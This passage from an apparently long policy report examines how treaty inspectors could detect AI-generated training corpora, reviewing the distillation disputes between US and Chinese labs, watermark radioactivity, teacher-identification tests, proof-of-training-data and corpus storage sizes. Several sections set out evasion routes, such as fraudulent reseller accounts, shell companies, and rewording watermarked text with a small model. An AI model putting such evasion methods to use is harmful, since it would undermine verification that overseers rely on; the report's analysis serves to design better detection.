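The corpus would equal about an hour of Google's traffic from developers. Generating it over a year would require 3.8 million tokens a minute. Rijo reports that Google's developer traffic grew by 40 per cent in three months, an increase of about 9 billion tokens a minute, which is more than 2,000 times the rate needed for the corpus. A verifier looking only at total traffic therefore could not detect the corpus.

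These shares are somewhat misleading because the totals include input, while a corpus consists only of output. The Decoder also points out that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort, not actual use. If output made up only 1 per cent of Google's tokens, as it did for agents on OpenRouter, its models would have written about 32 trillion tokens in a month in 2026. A corpus of two trillion tokens would then be 6 per cent of a month's output, or about half a per cent of a year's. Google's real ratio isn't public and may be quite different. Still, an agreement that has operators report totals should have them report output separately, since a large corpus's share of output could be up to a hundred times its share of the total.

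Separate reporting wouldn't help much in detecting smaller corpora. The 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train six capable student models equal about eight seconds of Google's traffic from developers. Even when compared with output tokens alone, they are about 0.01 per cent of the assumed monthly total of 32 trillion.

It also wouldn't help if the company trained on the answers its models gave customers. On the same assumption, Google's models generate two trillion tokens in less than two days of normal operation.

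## What the distillation disputes between AI companies show about detection

Companies that sell access to AI models have already tried to detect training-data generation in their own traffic. Since early 2025, American developers have accused Chinese competitors of collecting their models' answers in bulk and training on them. The developers object to competitors doing this without permission and through false accounts, but not to distillation itself, since AI companies routinely distil their own models.

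The distillation disputes are the best real-world evidence on whether anyone notices large-scale harvesting of model outputs. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and doesn't sell access to them in China.

### The first complaints

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI has been drawing attention to the practice since early 2025. It complained then that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave no public count of requests or accounts, so outsiders couldn't judge how many outputs DeepSeek had taken or how much they had helped. DeepSeek had already released its R1 model, so the complaint came too late to affect it.

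The accusations became more specific a year later. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation attacks, and that Google cited one of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese laboratories of having over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

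Individual requests looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, a request any business might make. The pattern became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic linked the accounts to companies by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also checked the timing against the company's published product plans.

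Anthropic gave no starting dates, so nobody can work out how long the three campaigns ran before it noticed them. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly by the time TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

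### The letter about Alibaba

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the campaign began on 22 April, Anthropic detected it within seven weeks.

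Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. It also hadn't replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the accusation two weeks later.

In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, at least 122 million of which were not in the June figure. Alibaba may have continued after the letter, or Anthropic may have missed most of the traffic when it wrote, or both. Anthropic tried to stop the campaign, but when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. At the peak, Alibaba's operators ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

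### The US government's accusations

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of harvesting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

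A Moonshot employee answered the accusation by pointing out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes this reply and experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". The timing is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 on Fable from the start, because pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters surely takes longer than 15 days. It is weaker evidence against a final round of training on Fable's answers. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their much smaller student model in 26 minutes, and a large developer could probably fine-tune on a few billion tokens within days.

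On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. According to Pogorelec's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say Z.AI alone extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

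If the agencies' dates are right, distillation often went on for some time before it became public. DeepSeek had been collecting data since at least late 2024, at least some weeks before OpenAI complained. Moonshot started by mid-2025, more than half a year before Anthropic accused it. The agencies also say that Alibaba distilled Claude models in late 2025 and that StepFun did so between then and early 2026, but Anthropic named neither company in February. Anthropic may have missed them, or it may have known and preferred to keep watching.

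The details need some caution, however. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies linked the requests to each company. The models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released R1 at the start of 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3. Those updates may account for some of the list, but Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the agencies' own dates.

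The agencies also state that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's September report only weakly supports this. It mentions only one distillation case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. It describes Moonshot as mainly using Opus, an older line of Claude models.

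### Seven laboratories

Anthropic's September report covers seven laboratories. Five were also on the agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives all the counts Anthropic has made public.

| Published in 2026 | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
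| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

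Anthropic gave no September counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. The periods cover the traffic Anthropic observed, so they don't show when each campaign began or how soon Anthropic noticed it. The February accusation evidently didn't deter DeepSeek, whose count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February count.

An exchange isn't the same as a training example. Z.AI used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to have Claude clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic doesn't convert its counts into tokens. Alibaba's 151 million answers would have had to average over 13,000 tokens each to reach the two trillion tokens in the earlier example, so even this collection, the largest known, was probably smaller. But it has about 190 times as many items as the corpus DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1.

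The cases also show companies doing what the imaginary company did with the hotel-booking code. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, then ran their saved sessions through Claude to make training data. These prompts came from customers doing real work, so their content alone wouldn't have revealed that they were being used to make training data.

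### Why the accusations remain disputed

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank that wants to protect the US lead in AI, describes the February and June counts as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified. The September counts also come from Anthropic, which holds the logs. A false account doesn't by itself show that its user was harvesting training data. Anthropic says that the reseller networks mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, and an outsider can't tell how accurately the company separated the two.

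The size of the accused models' gains is even less certain. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant improvements in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but gives no scores. The published recipes discussed earlier make a sizeable gain plausible. Measuring it for Qwen or Kimi would require training the same model again without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do.

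Test results don't settle the question either. SCSP cites an index from Epoch AI on which the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. According to the agencies, several companies began or expanded their harvesting during 2025, while the gap was widening. Harvested data takes time to show up in a finished model and American models were improving too, so the widening gap is only weak evidence against a large effect from harvesting. SCSP accepts that benchmarks can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering progress.

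Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations, because it uses them to argue for stricter chip export controls, which would hurt its competitors. Its February report argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, because large-scale harvesting requires advanced chips. That part of the argument seems weak to the extent that the seller's chips generate the answers and training on a few billion tokens takes little compute. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called again for tighter controls in July, on the grounds that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

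The accusations also came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, linked the dispute with Alibaba to whether a frontier developer can defend its lead, and noted that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. The planned share sale may have discouraged the accusations as well as encouraged them, since a company looking for investors has some reason not to advertise that rivals can copy its product cheaply.

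Chinese officials have rejected the accusations without addressing the details. After the joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry didn't dispute the claims about particular companies or how they had routed their requests. The companies weren't publicly known to have disputed them either.

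Large-scale harvesting very probably took place, because Anthropic's evidence that the accused companies opened thousands of false accounts is fairly detailed and includes a method of attribution. The exact counts and the benefit to the accused models are much less certain. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and some of the experts quoted by Shen argue that it can't be intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output, but neither point addresses whether the companies opened the false accounts.

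### What gave the buyers away

The sellers could see prompts, accounts and payments, and they had a strong motive to catch the buyers. Even so, many of the signs came from how the buyers got access rather than from what they were making. The buyers were hiding their identities and locations, so they needed thousands of accounts, and those accounts shared payment methods, timing or network addresses. A buyer using one account in its own name would have produced far fewer signs.

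Anthropic now looks for signs that an account belongs to a reseller network and tries to trace the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. It has trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also want model companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, because a buyer can spread its requests across companies so that none sees the whole campaign.

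Somebody noticed every public case, so these cases are little help in estimating how many harvests succeed undetected. The smallest involved 100,000 queries. Muennighoff and colleagues collected fewer answers than that from a Gemini model and needed only 1,000 of them to train s1. A company seeking a few thousand excellent traces might never appear in a public report. Providers may also find small cases and not bother to publish them.

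Buying transcripts is harder to detect than sending requests to the model. SenseTime's training pipeline included conversations bought from vendors, which had recorded people using Claude through other companies' services. To Anthropic, each conversation would have looked like an ordinary user getting help. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned of the purchases, but SenseTime also used Claude to write the pipeline and monitor training runs, and those sessions would have shown what the transcripts were for.

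Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax wanted to harvest the customers' exchanges. The inference is reasonable, but finding the exchanges in a training file would be more direct evidence.

### When the operator collects its own outputs

Under a treaty, the company running the model may itself want the data. It then needs no false accounts, pays nobody and breaks no seller's terms of service. Its engineers can describe the job as they would any other internal project, and its security team has no reason to investigate.

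Anthropic noticed 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek also used its own model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples for the models it distilled from R1. No outside seller saw that work, and it is publicly known because DeepSeek published its method. An outside seller also wouldn't see a company generate training data with an open model that it had downloaded and ran on its own chips. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

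Some of the providers' countermeasures also fail when the seller and buyer are the same company. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. An operator wouldn't knowingly spoil its own training data, and would have little reason to watermark it honestly. Identity checks would only confirm that the request came from the company's own staff.

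A treaty verifier would also need to look at many requests together, and random checks are poorly suited to this. The scheme from Cankaya and colleagues is designed to catch false records, but the records of an openly declared corpus job are true, and each looks as harmless as the data analyst prompt. If the job makes up 0.1 per cent of all records, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three from it, far too few to reveal a pattern. The verifier would need to search all the prompts for repeated structures inside the sealed facility, which is a much larger and more intrusive task than rerunning a sample.

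Inspectors might learn more from the engineers' work than from the generated text. A request for a script that filters solved problems for a training run shows what the problems are for, which is hard to tell from the problems themselves. Anthropic learned a good deal this way, because Alibaba, Z.AI and SenseTime all used Claude to help build their training systems. If a treaty required a company's internal use of AI to be recorded, inspector agents could search its programming sessions for similar work. Ordinary research would trigger some alarms, and an operator that knew about the search could have engineers write the most revealing code themselves or with a small model on an unmonitored computer.

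Checking against outside records could also help. Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's product plans and received confirmation from other companies. Treaty inspectors could similarly compare a large internal job with the operator's hiring, budgets and planned releases, and ask a cloud provider or data vendor for its account of a transaction. This works best when the operator needs something from another company. If it owns its chips, uses its own model and writes its own prompts, inspectors can consult only its own staff and records.

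These disputes also show how hard it would be to get both sides to accept what a company detects. Anthropic named companies and traced some accounts to individual researchers, but the Chinese government still dismissed the accusations, and no neutral body has examined the logs. In a treaty, the sealed facility could let both sides test such evidence without releasing customers' conversations. The negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as a violation, since American officials call unauthorised distillation theft and China's commerce ministry calls distillation a normal technical and commercial matter.

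American sellers' experience is most relevant to an agreement that leaves the strongest models with a few monitored operators and limits who may collect their outputs. Under such an agreement, a seller would still have a reason to catch a foreign buyer that breaks those limits, and it would see the same prompts and payments as it does today. It would probably notice a campaign of several million exchanges, though perhaps only after months. It might be less vigilant towards a friendly company or a customer favoured by its own government. Banning a buyer's accounts would not remove the answers the buyer had already saved.

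## Whether a finished model reveals what it was trained on

A buyer who releases a model trained on those saved answers risks discovery, as does a company that trained on its own model's outputs. A verifier can then test the model's behaviour, examine its weights or ask the developer for records. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors already get the data for large declared runs, so tests on the finished model matter most when nobody declared the run or when the declared data may be incomplete.

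### How a watermark gets into a student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model generates text. In a common version, before each token is picked, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to compute a random-looking list of "green" tokens, perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary, and raises their scores. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. About a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and noticeably more are green in watermarked text.

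A student trained on marked text picks up a little of this preference, because training makes the tokens in that text more probable and more of them are green than chance would produce. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity. The trace is usually too faint to find by running the ordinary watermark test on the student's writing. When the student's weights are available, the paper instead feeds the student marked text from the teacher and checks how often its predicted next token is green. This puts the student back in the contexts where it would have learned the preference.

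The test works because it can count so many tokens. If a quarter of tokens are green by chance, a model not trained on the watermarked text would reach a share of at least 25.4 per cent over 225,000 tokens only about once in 100,000 tries. That probability is called the p-value.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. Sander and colleagues then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The marked share they needed depended on what the tester had:

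| Access to the student | Tester has the teacher's original outputs? | Marked share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | About 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

To keep false alarms rare, the tester has to count each combination of a token and the few tokens before it only once, and skip places where those preceding tokens had already appeared in the marked text given to the student. With the first step alone, innocent models still got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ when the tester had only their answers.

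The recording scheme from Cankaya and colleagues would preserve the original outputs, but that helps less than the table suggests, because the tester would hold everything the teacher wrote and the student would have trained on only a small part of it. When the student model in Sander and colleagues' experiment had used only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the text the tester held, the result was about 10⁻⁶, little better than with none of the originals. A corpus of two trillion tokens is about half a per cent of Google's yearly output, on the earlier assumptions about its traffic. The verifier would therefore first have to narrow the search to a suspicious account or job.

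### How the mark fades

In Sander and colleagues' test, where a tenth of the original data was watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace, raising its p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that further training on normal text removes a learned watermark from student models, and that they need many examples to learn the subtler kinds. A watermark that computed each green list from the previous four tokens instead of two left almost no detectable trace, even in a student trained entirely on watermarked text.

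Mathematics and code are harder to mark than conversation because there is often only one sensible next token. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in student model to choose the green tokens that a real student is most likely to learn. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, this method gave a p-value of 0.01, against 0.09 for the ordinary watermark. That is an improvement, but a test with a threshold of 0.01 would still wrongly flag one in a hundred models that had not trained on the marked text. Stronger marks gave better evidence but made the answers worse, and the evidence weakened as the marked share of the training data fell.

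That share depends on the stage of training at which the student is given the text. DeepSeek fine-tuned its students entirely on 4.3 billion tokens of reasoning examples. In a pre-training run of 36 trillion tokens, the same examples would make up about 0.01 per cent of the data, far below any share in the table.

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) watermark training data by adding passages about an invented entity. A tester can later check whether a model was trained on the data by asking it about the entity, without access to its weights. They designed the watermark to get past data filters and survive later training. It suits a published dataset better than a chat service, whose customers wouldn't want invented facts in their answers.

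An operator that controls both teacher and student can switch off an ordinary watermark, since it is part of the software that picks tokens. On monitored chips, the reruns proposed by Cankaya and colleagues should detect this, because a rerun with the watermark on wouldn't reproduce text written with it off. But the operator could leave the watermark on and then have a small model without one reword the text elsewhere. By the rule of thumb for rewriting, a 1.7-billion-parameter model could reword 4.3 billion tokens on one H100 in about eight hours at peak speed, or perhaps a few days in practice. A model that small might garble difficult solutions, though the operator could check the final answers again.

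### Comparing a model with its possible teachers

When there is no watermark, a tester can look for signs that the suspected student has become more like a particular teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspected student with an earlier version of itself, measuring how much better the newer version predicts text from each of several candidate teachers. The earlier version is needed as a baseline because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

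The method is very good at identifying a teacher when the correct one is among the candidates. It identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released students that Rawat and colleagues tested. In a controlled experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But when the tester used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method never identified R1.

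A verifier usually has to answer the harder question of whether distillation happened at all. On students that Rawat and colleagues trained themselves, the method was right 83 per cent of the time when calibrated on students of the same teachers, but only 61 per cent for a new teacher, where guessing would give 50. With the true teacher missing from the list, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also identified only one of seven students of a Llama model that doesn't write long reasoning traces.

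Style can provide a further clue. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual characters more often than other models do, and student models trained on o1's text do too. Rawat and colleagues treat this as a cue rather than proof, because they tested it with only 100 prompts from a single set. Three Gemma models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1 also showed the same pattern more weakly. A developer could remove such characters with a short script.

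Two related tests need more from the tester:

- Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one without it, and see which set the suspect resembles. In a small preliminary study, they caught every distilled model at a threshold that would wrongly accuse two innocent models in a hundred. For a large suspect, training the comparison models would be expensive and might itself exceed a treaty's limits.
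- *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in the other direction. The tester gives the suspect's outputs to the possible teacher and checks whether it scores them higher than other models' outputs. This requires access to the teacher's internal scores, and so the cooperation of its owner.

An operator that trained on its own model's outputs can defeat all of these by never disclosing the teacher. Even a known teacher is harder to identify as the source if it belongs to the same family as the student. When Rawat and colleagues tested models of unknown origin, they left out a suspect's close relatives because their similarity would have produced trivial matches. The same problem arises when a company trains its next model on the last one's answers.

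### Tracing weights and individual texts

Lineage tests check whether one model's weights descend from another's. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends both models random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. It then compares that rate with the rate for unrelated control models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to models with several ancestors, using 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters.

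These tests need only the models' outputs and a good set of controls. They could help enforce a lower limit on post-training by exposing a supposedly new model as a modified old one. They reveal much less about training data, because a model built on a given base has the same ancestry whether it learned from human solutions or from a teacher model's.

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict text they were trained on a little better than similar text they weren't. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods, which requires training many reference models for comparison, on models with up to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings the method scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Given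 one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would therefore pick the training text less than 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence adds up over many texts. With the student's weights and the exact texts, Sander and colleagues could detect, at a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰, that their fine-tuned student had trained on the teacher's outputs, even without a watermark. The approach failed without the texts, so it suits a verifier that has found a corpus and wants to know whether a model trained on it. Leaving out a watermark wouldn't help the operator evade this test, but deleting the corpus or rewriting it before training probably would.

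### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the kind of experiment they introduced, the teacher is told to love cats and then asked to continue lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. A student trained on the rest becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

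Subliminal learning has limited use as a hidden mark that the operator couldn't find in the data, because teacher and student have to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) explains that the teacher's preference shifts the numbers it generates through accidental connections inside the model, which only a near-identical student shares. The effect is therefore strongest within one model family, where comparisons between teacher and student are least useful. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

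Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect more fragile still. They saw it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a technique called LoRA that takes little compute, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers when the test began with the standing instruction used in its training, but in only 13 per cent without it, against 9 per cent before training. On Llama 3.1, Nief and colleagues saw no effect, whereas Hadley and Gultepe saw a very strong one.

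A student model's trait is also only weak evidence of which teacher it learned from. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's own. Nobody has worked out an error rate for using subliminal learning as evidence, and an operator could avoid the effect by training all the weights.

### Proving which data a developer used

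With the developer's cooperation, a verifier can check the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure called proof of training data:

1. The developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number. That number determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single item changes the whole order.
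2. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so the verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the data declared for the stage before it.
4. The verifier picks some stages, retrains them and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

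The tests in the first and third steps add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for the original training, and retraining adds more. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the procedure detected when developers had joined two different runs together or invented checkpoints. Retraining also detected when a developer had added 5 per cent of undeclared code to one of eighteen stages.

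The verifier can still miss smaller additions, however. It retrains only a few stages, and normally finds suspicious ones by looking for an unusually large change in the weights. A developer can disguise that change by dropping some declared data to make room for the secret data. This is a serious weakness, because Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to greatly improve a student model. Choi and colleagues' procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. And the developer has to reveal its data and weights, so rival states would need a computing facility that both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a tall order.

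Even a perfect proof establishes only which files the developer used. If one file contains a million worked mathematics problems, the hashes and checkpoints would be equally valid whether teachers wrote the solutions, a permitted model generated them last year, or the developer bought them from a reseller. This method doesn't rely on the operator adding a watermark, but the operator can still declare every file and lie about where the contents came from.

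*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests filling this gap by tracing a random sample of the data. For each text, the developer would point to its place in a public dataset, name the third party that supplied it or, if it is synthetic, produce the program that generated it. The check on synthetic data is strong if the program can be rerun exactly. In the earlier example, the developer who understated the size of its teacher model would have to produce the smaller model it claimed to have used and have that model reproduce the same text.

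### What a treaty could demand

The agreement could require watermarks on all approved models. If each model had its own key and the key changed every month, a watermark detected in a finished model could reveal which teacher model generated its training text and roughly when. That would help enforce a ban on training with text generated during the agreement. But anyone who already has a copy of an open model can run it without a watermark. Watermarked answers would also spread across the web. If the hotel-booking customer published the forty lines of code, an honest developer might collect them and train on them. A trace in a finished model would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a violation.

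The parties would also have to decide who holds the keys. An operator with the keys could test its own student model in private and keep training until the trace faded. A foreign verifier with the keys could identify AI-written text anywhere, including in another government's published documents. The sealed facility could hold the keys for testing, but the software that writes marked text needs them too, so copies would also have to be stored in tamper-resistant hardware beside the chips.

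A treaty could instead require a signed provenance record for every generated dataset. The record would list the model, the date, the number of tokens generated and discarded, and a hash of the file, and both sides could check its digital signature. Each script that cut or filtered the file would add a new record linked to the old one. These records would supply the figures needed to calculate the compute used for generation. But anyone can copy text without its record and call it human writing, so signatures alone protect only against changes to records that were made honestly.

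The treaty would therefore have to require developers to account for everything they train on. Text without a signed record would be allowed only if it came from an agreed archive of older material or from a source that confirmed supplying it. Inspectors could check random passages. If 4.3 billion unexplained tokens were hidden in a run on a trillion, checking about 700 passages would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the hidden ones. The inspectors would still have to recognise a false explanation, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that suppliers can be compromised and that someone can plant material in public datasets. The rule would also make it harder for developers to use most new writing on the web, because it comes with no record.

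This is the strongest of the three demands, because a developer can't satisfy it by leaving something out. Watermarks would also help catch foreign buyers and leaked text. But the demand covers only training runs that developers have to declare. Under the MIRI draft, it wouldn't cover the run on 1.6 million stored solutions unless negotiators extended the duty to smaller runs by companies with large models.

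## How little space a generated corpus needs

Inspectors could also look for the training data itself before anyone trains on it. Their chances of finding it depend on how much storage space it takes up. The developer in the earlier worked example generated two trillion tokens and kept 500 billion. As plain text, the kept tokens fit on a single disk drive with plenty of space left over.

### From two terabytes to 128 petabytes

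A token averages about four characters of English, at one byte each, so 500 billion tokens fill about 2 terabytes. Storing each token's vocabulary number instead of its text would roughly halve that. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte drive at about €500 in early 2026, so the corpus would use about €36 worth of disk.

Published datasets suggest that this estimate is, if anything, a little high. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a collection of web pages, holds 15 trillion tokens in 44 terabytes, or 2.9 bytes per token. At that rate the corpus would need only 1.5 terabytes. FinePhrase, the open corpus from Niklaus and colleagues, has 486 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as the example. Su, Kong and colleagues released 1.9 trillion generated tokens in *Nemotron-CC*, which would take up less than 8 terabytes. Collections of reasoning traces are far smaller. The 4.3 billion tokens that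 DeepSeek used to train its six student models come to about 17 gigabytes. The 1,000 traces behind s1 come to perhaps 20 megabytes, small enough to send as an email attachment.

The file is much larger if it also stores the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, count 6 bytes for each token stored with its probability, four for the token's number in the vocabulary and two for the probability. Storing the 50 most likely tokens at every position takes 300 bytes per position, or 150 terabytes for the corpus. Storing all the probabilities for a vocabulary of 128,000, at 2 bytes each, takes 128 petabytes (128,000 terabytes).

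Other estimates of the full size differ mainly in how precisely they record each probability. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) also gives 128 petabytes, but for a trillion tokens, which implies one byte per probability. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) gives 58.6 petabytes for only 100 billion tokens, with four bytes per probability and a slightly larger vocabulary. Its researchers called that unaffordable and kept only the most likely tokens, which cut the file to about 15 terabytes.

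### Which kind of distillation needs which file

Most of the training recipes described earlier need only text from the generating model. These include the recipes for DeepSeek's distilled models, s1 and the models trained on rewritten web pages.

Developers store token probabilities when they want a student model to learn the teacher's alternatives as well as its choices. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter teacher over 1.7 trillion tokens of existing documents and saved the 256 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained three smaller models from the same file. It took 1.5 petabytes after ordinary compression. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would take about 440 terabytes.

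Keeping only the most likely tokens is wasteful. When Anshumann and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter student this way, keeping 50 tokens per position gave only 5 per cent of the improvement over ordinary training that full probabilities gave. Dropping the rest makes the teacher's predictions look more certain than they were and hides the less likely tokens. Assigning the missing probability to the token that actually came next raised the figure to 83 per cent. But drawing about 12 tokens at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, worked as well as keeping the full probabilities. It also came close to full distillation with a 3-billion-parameter student, the largest they tried. At 6 bytes per token, that file would need only 36 terabytes.

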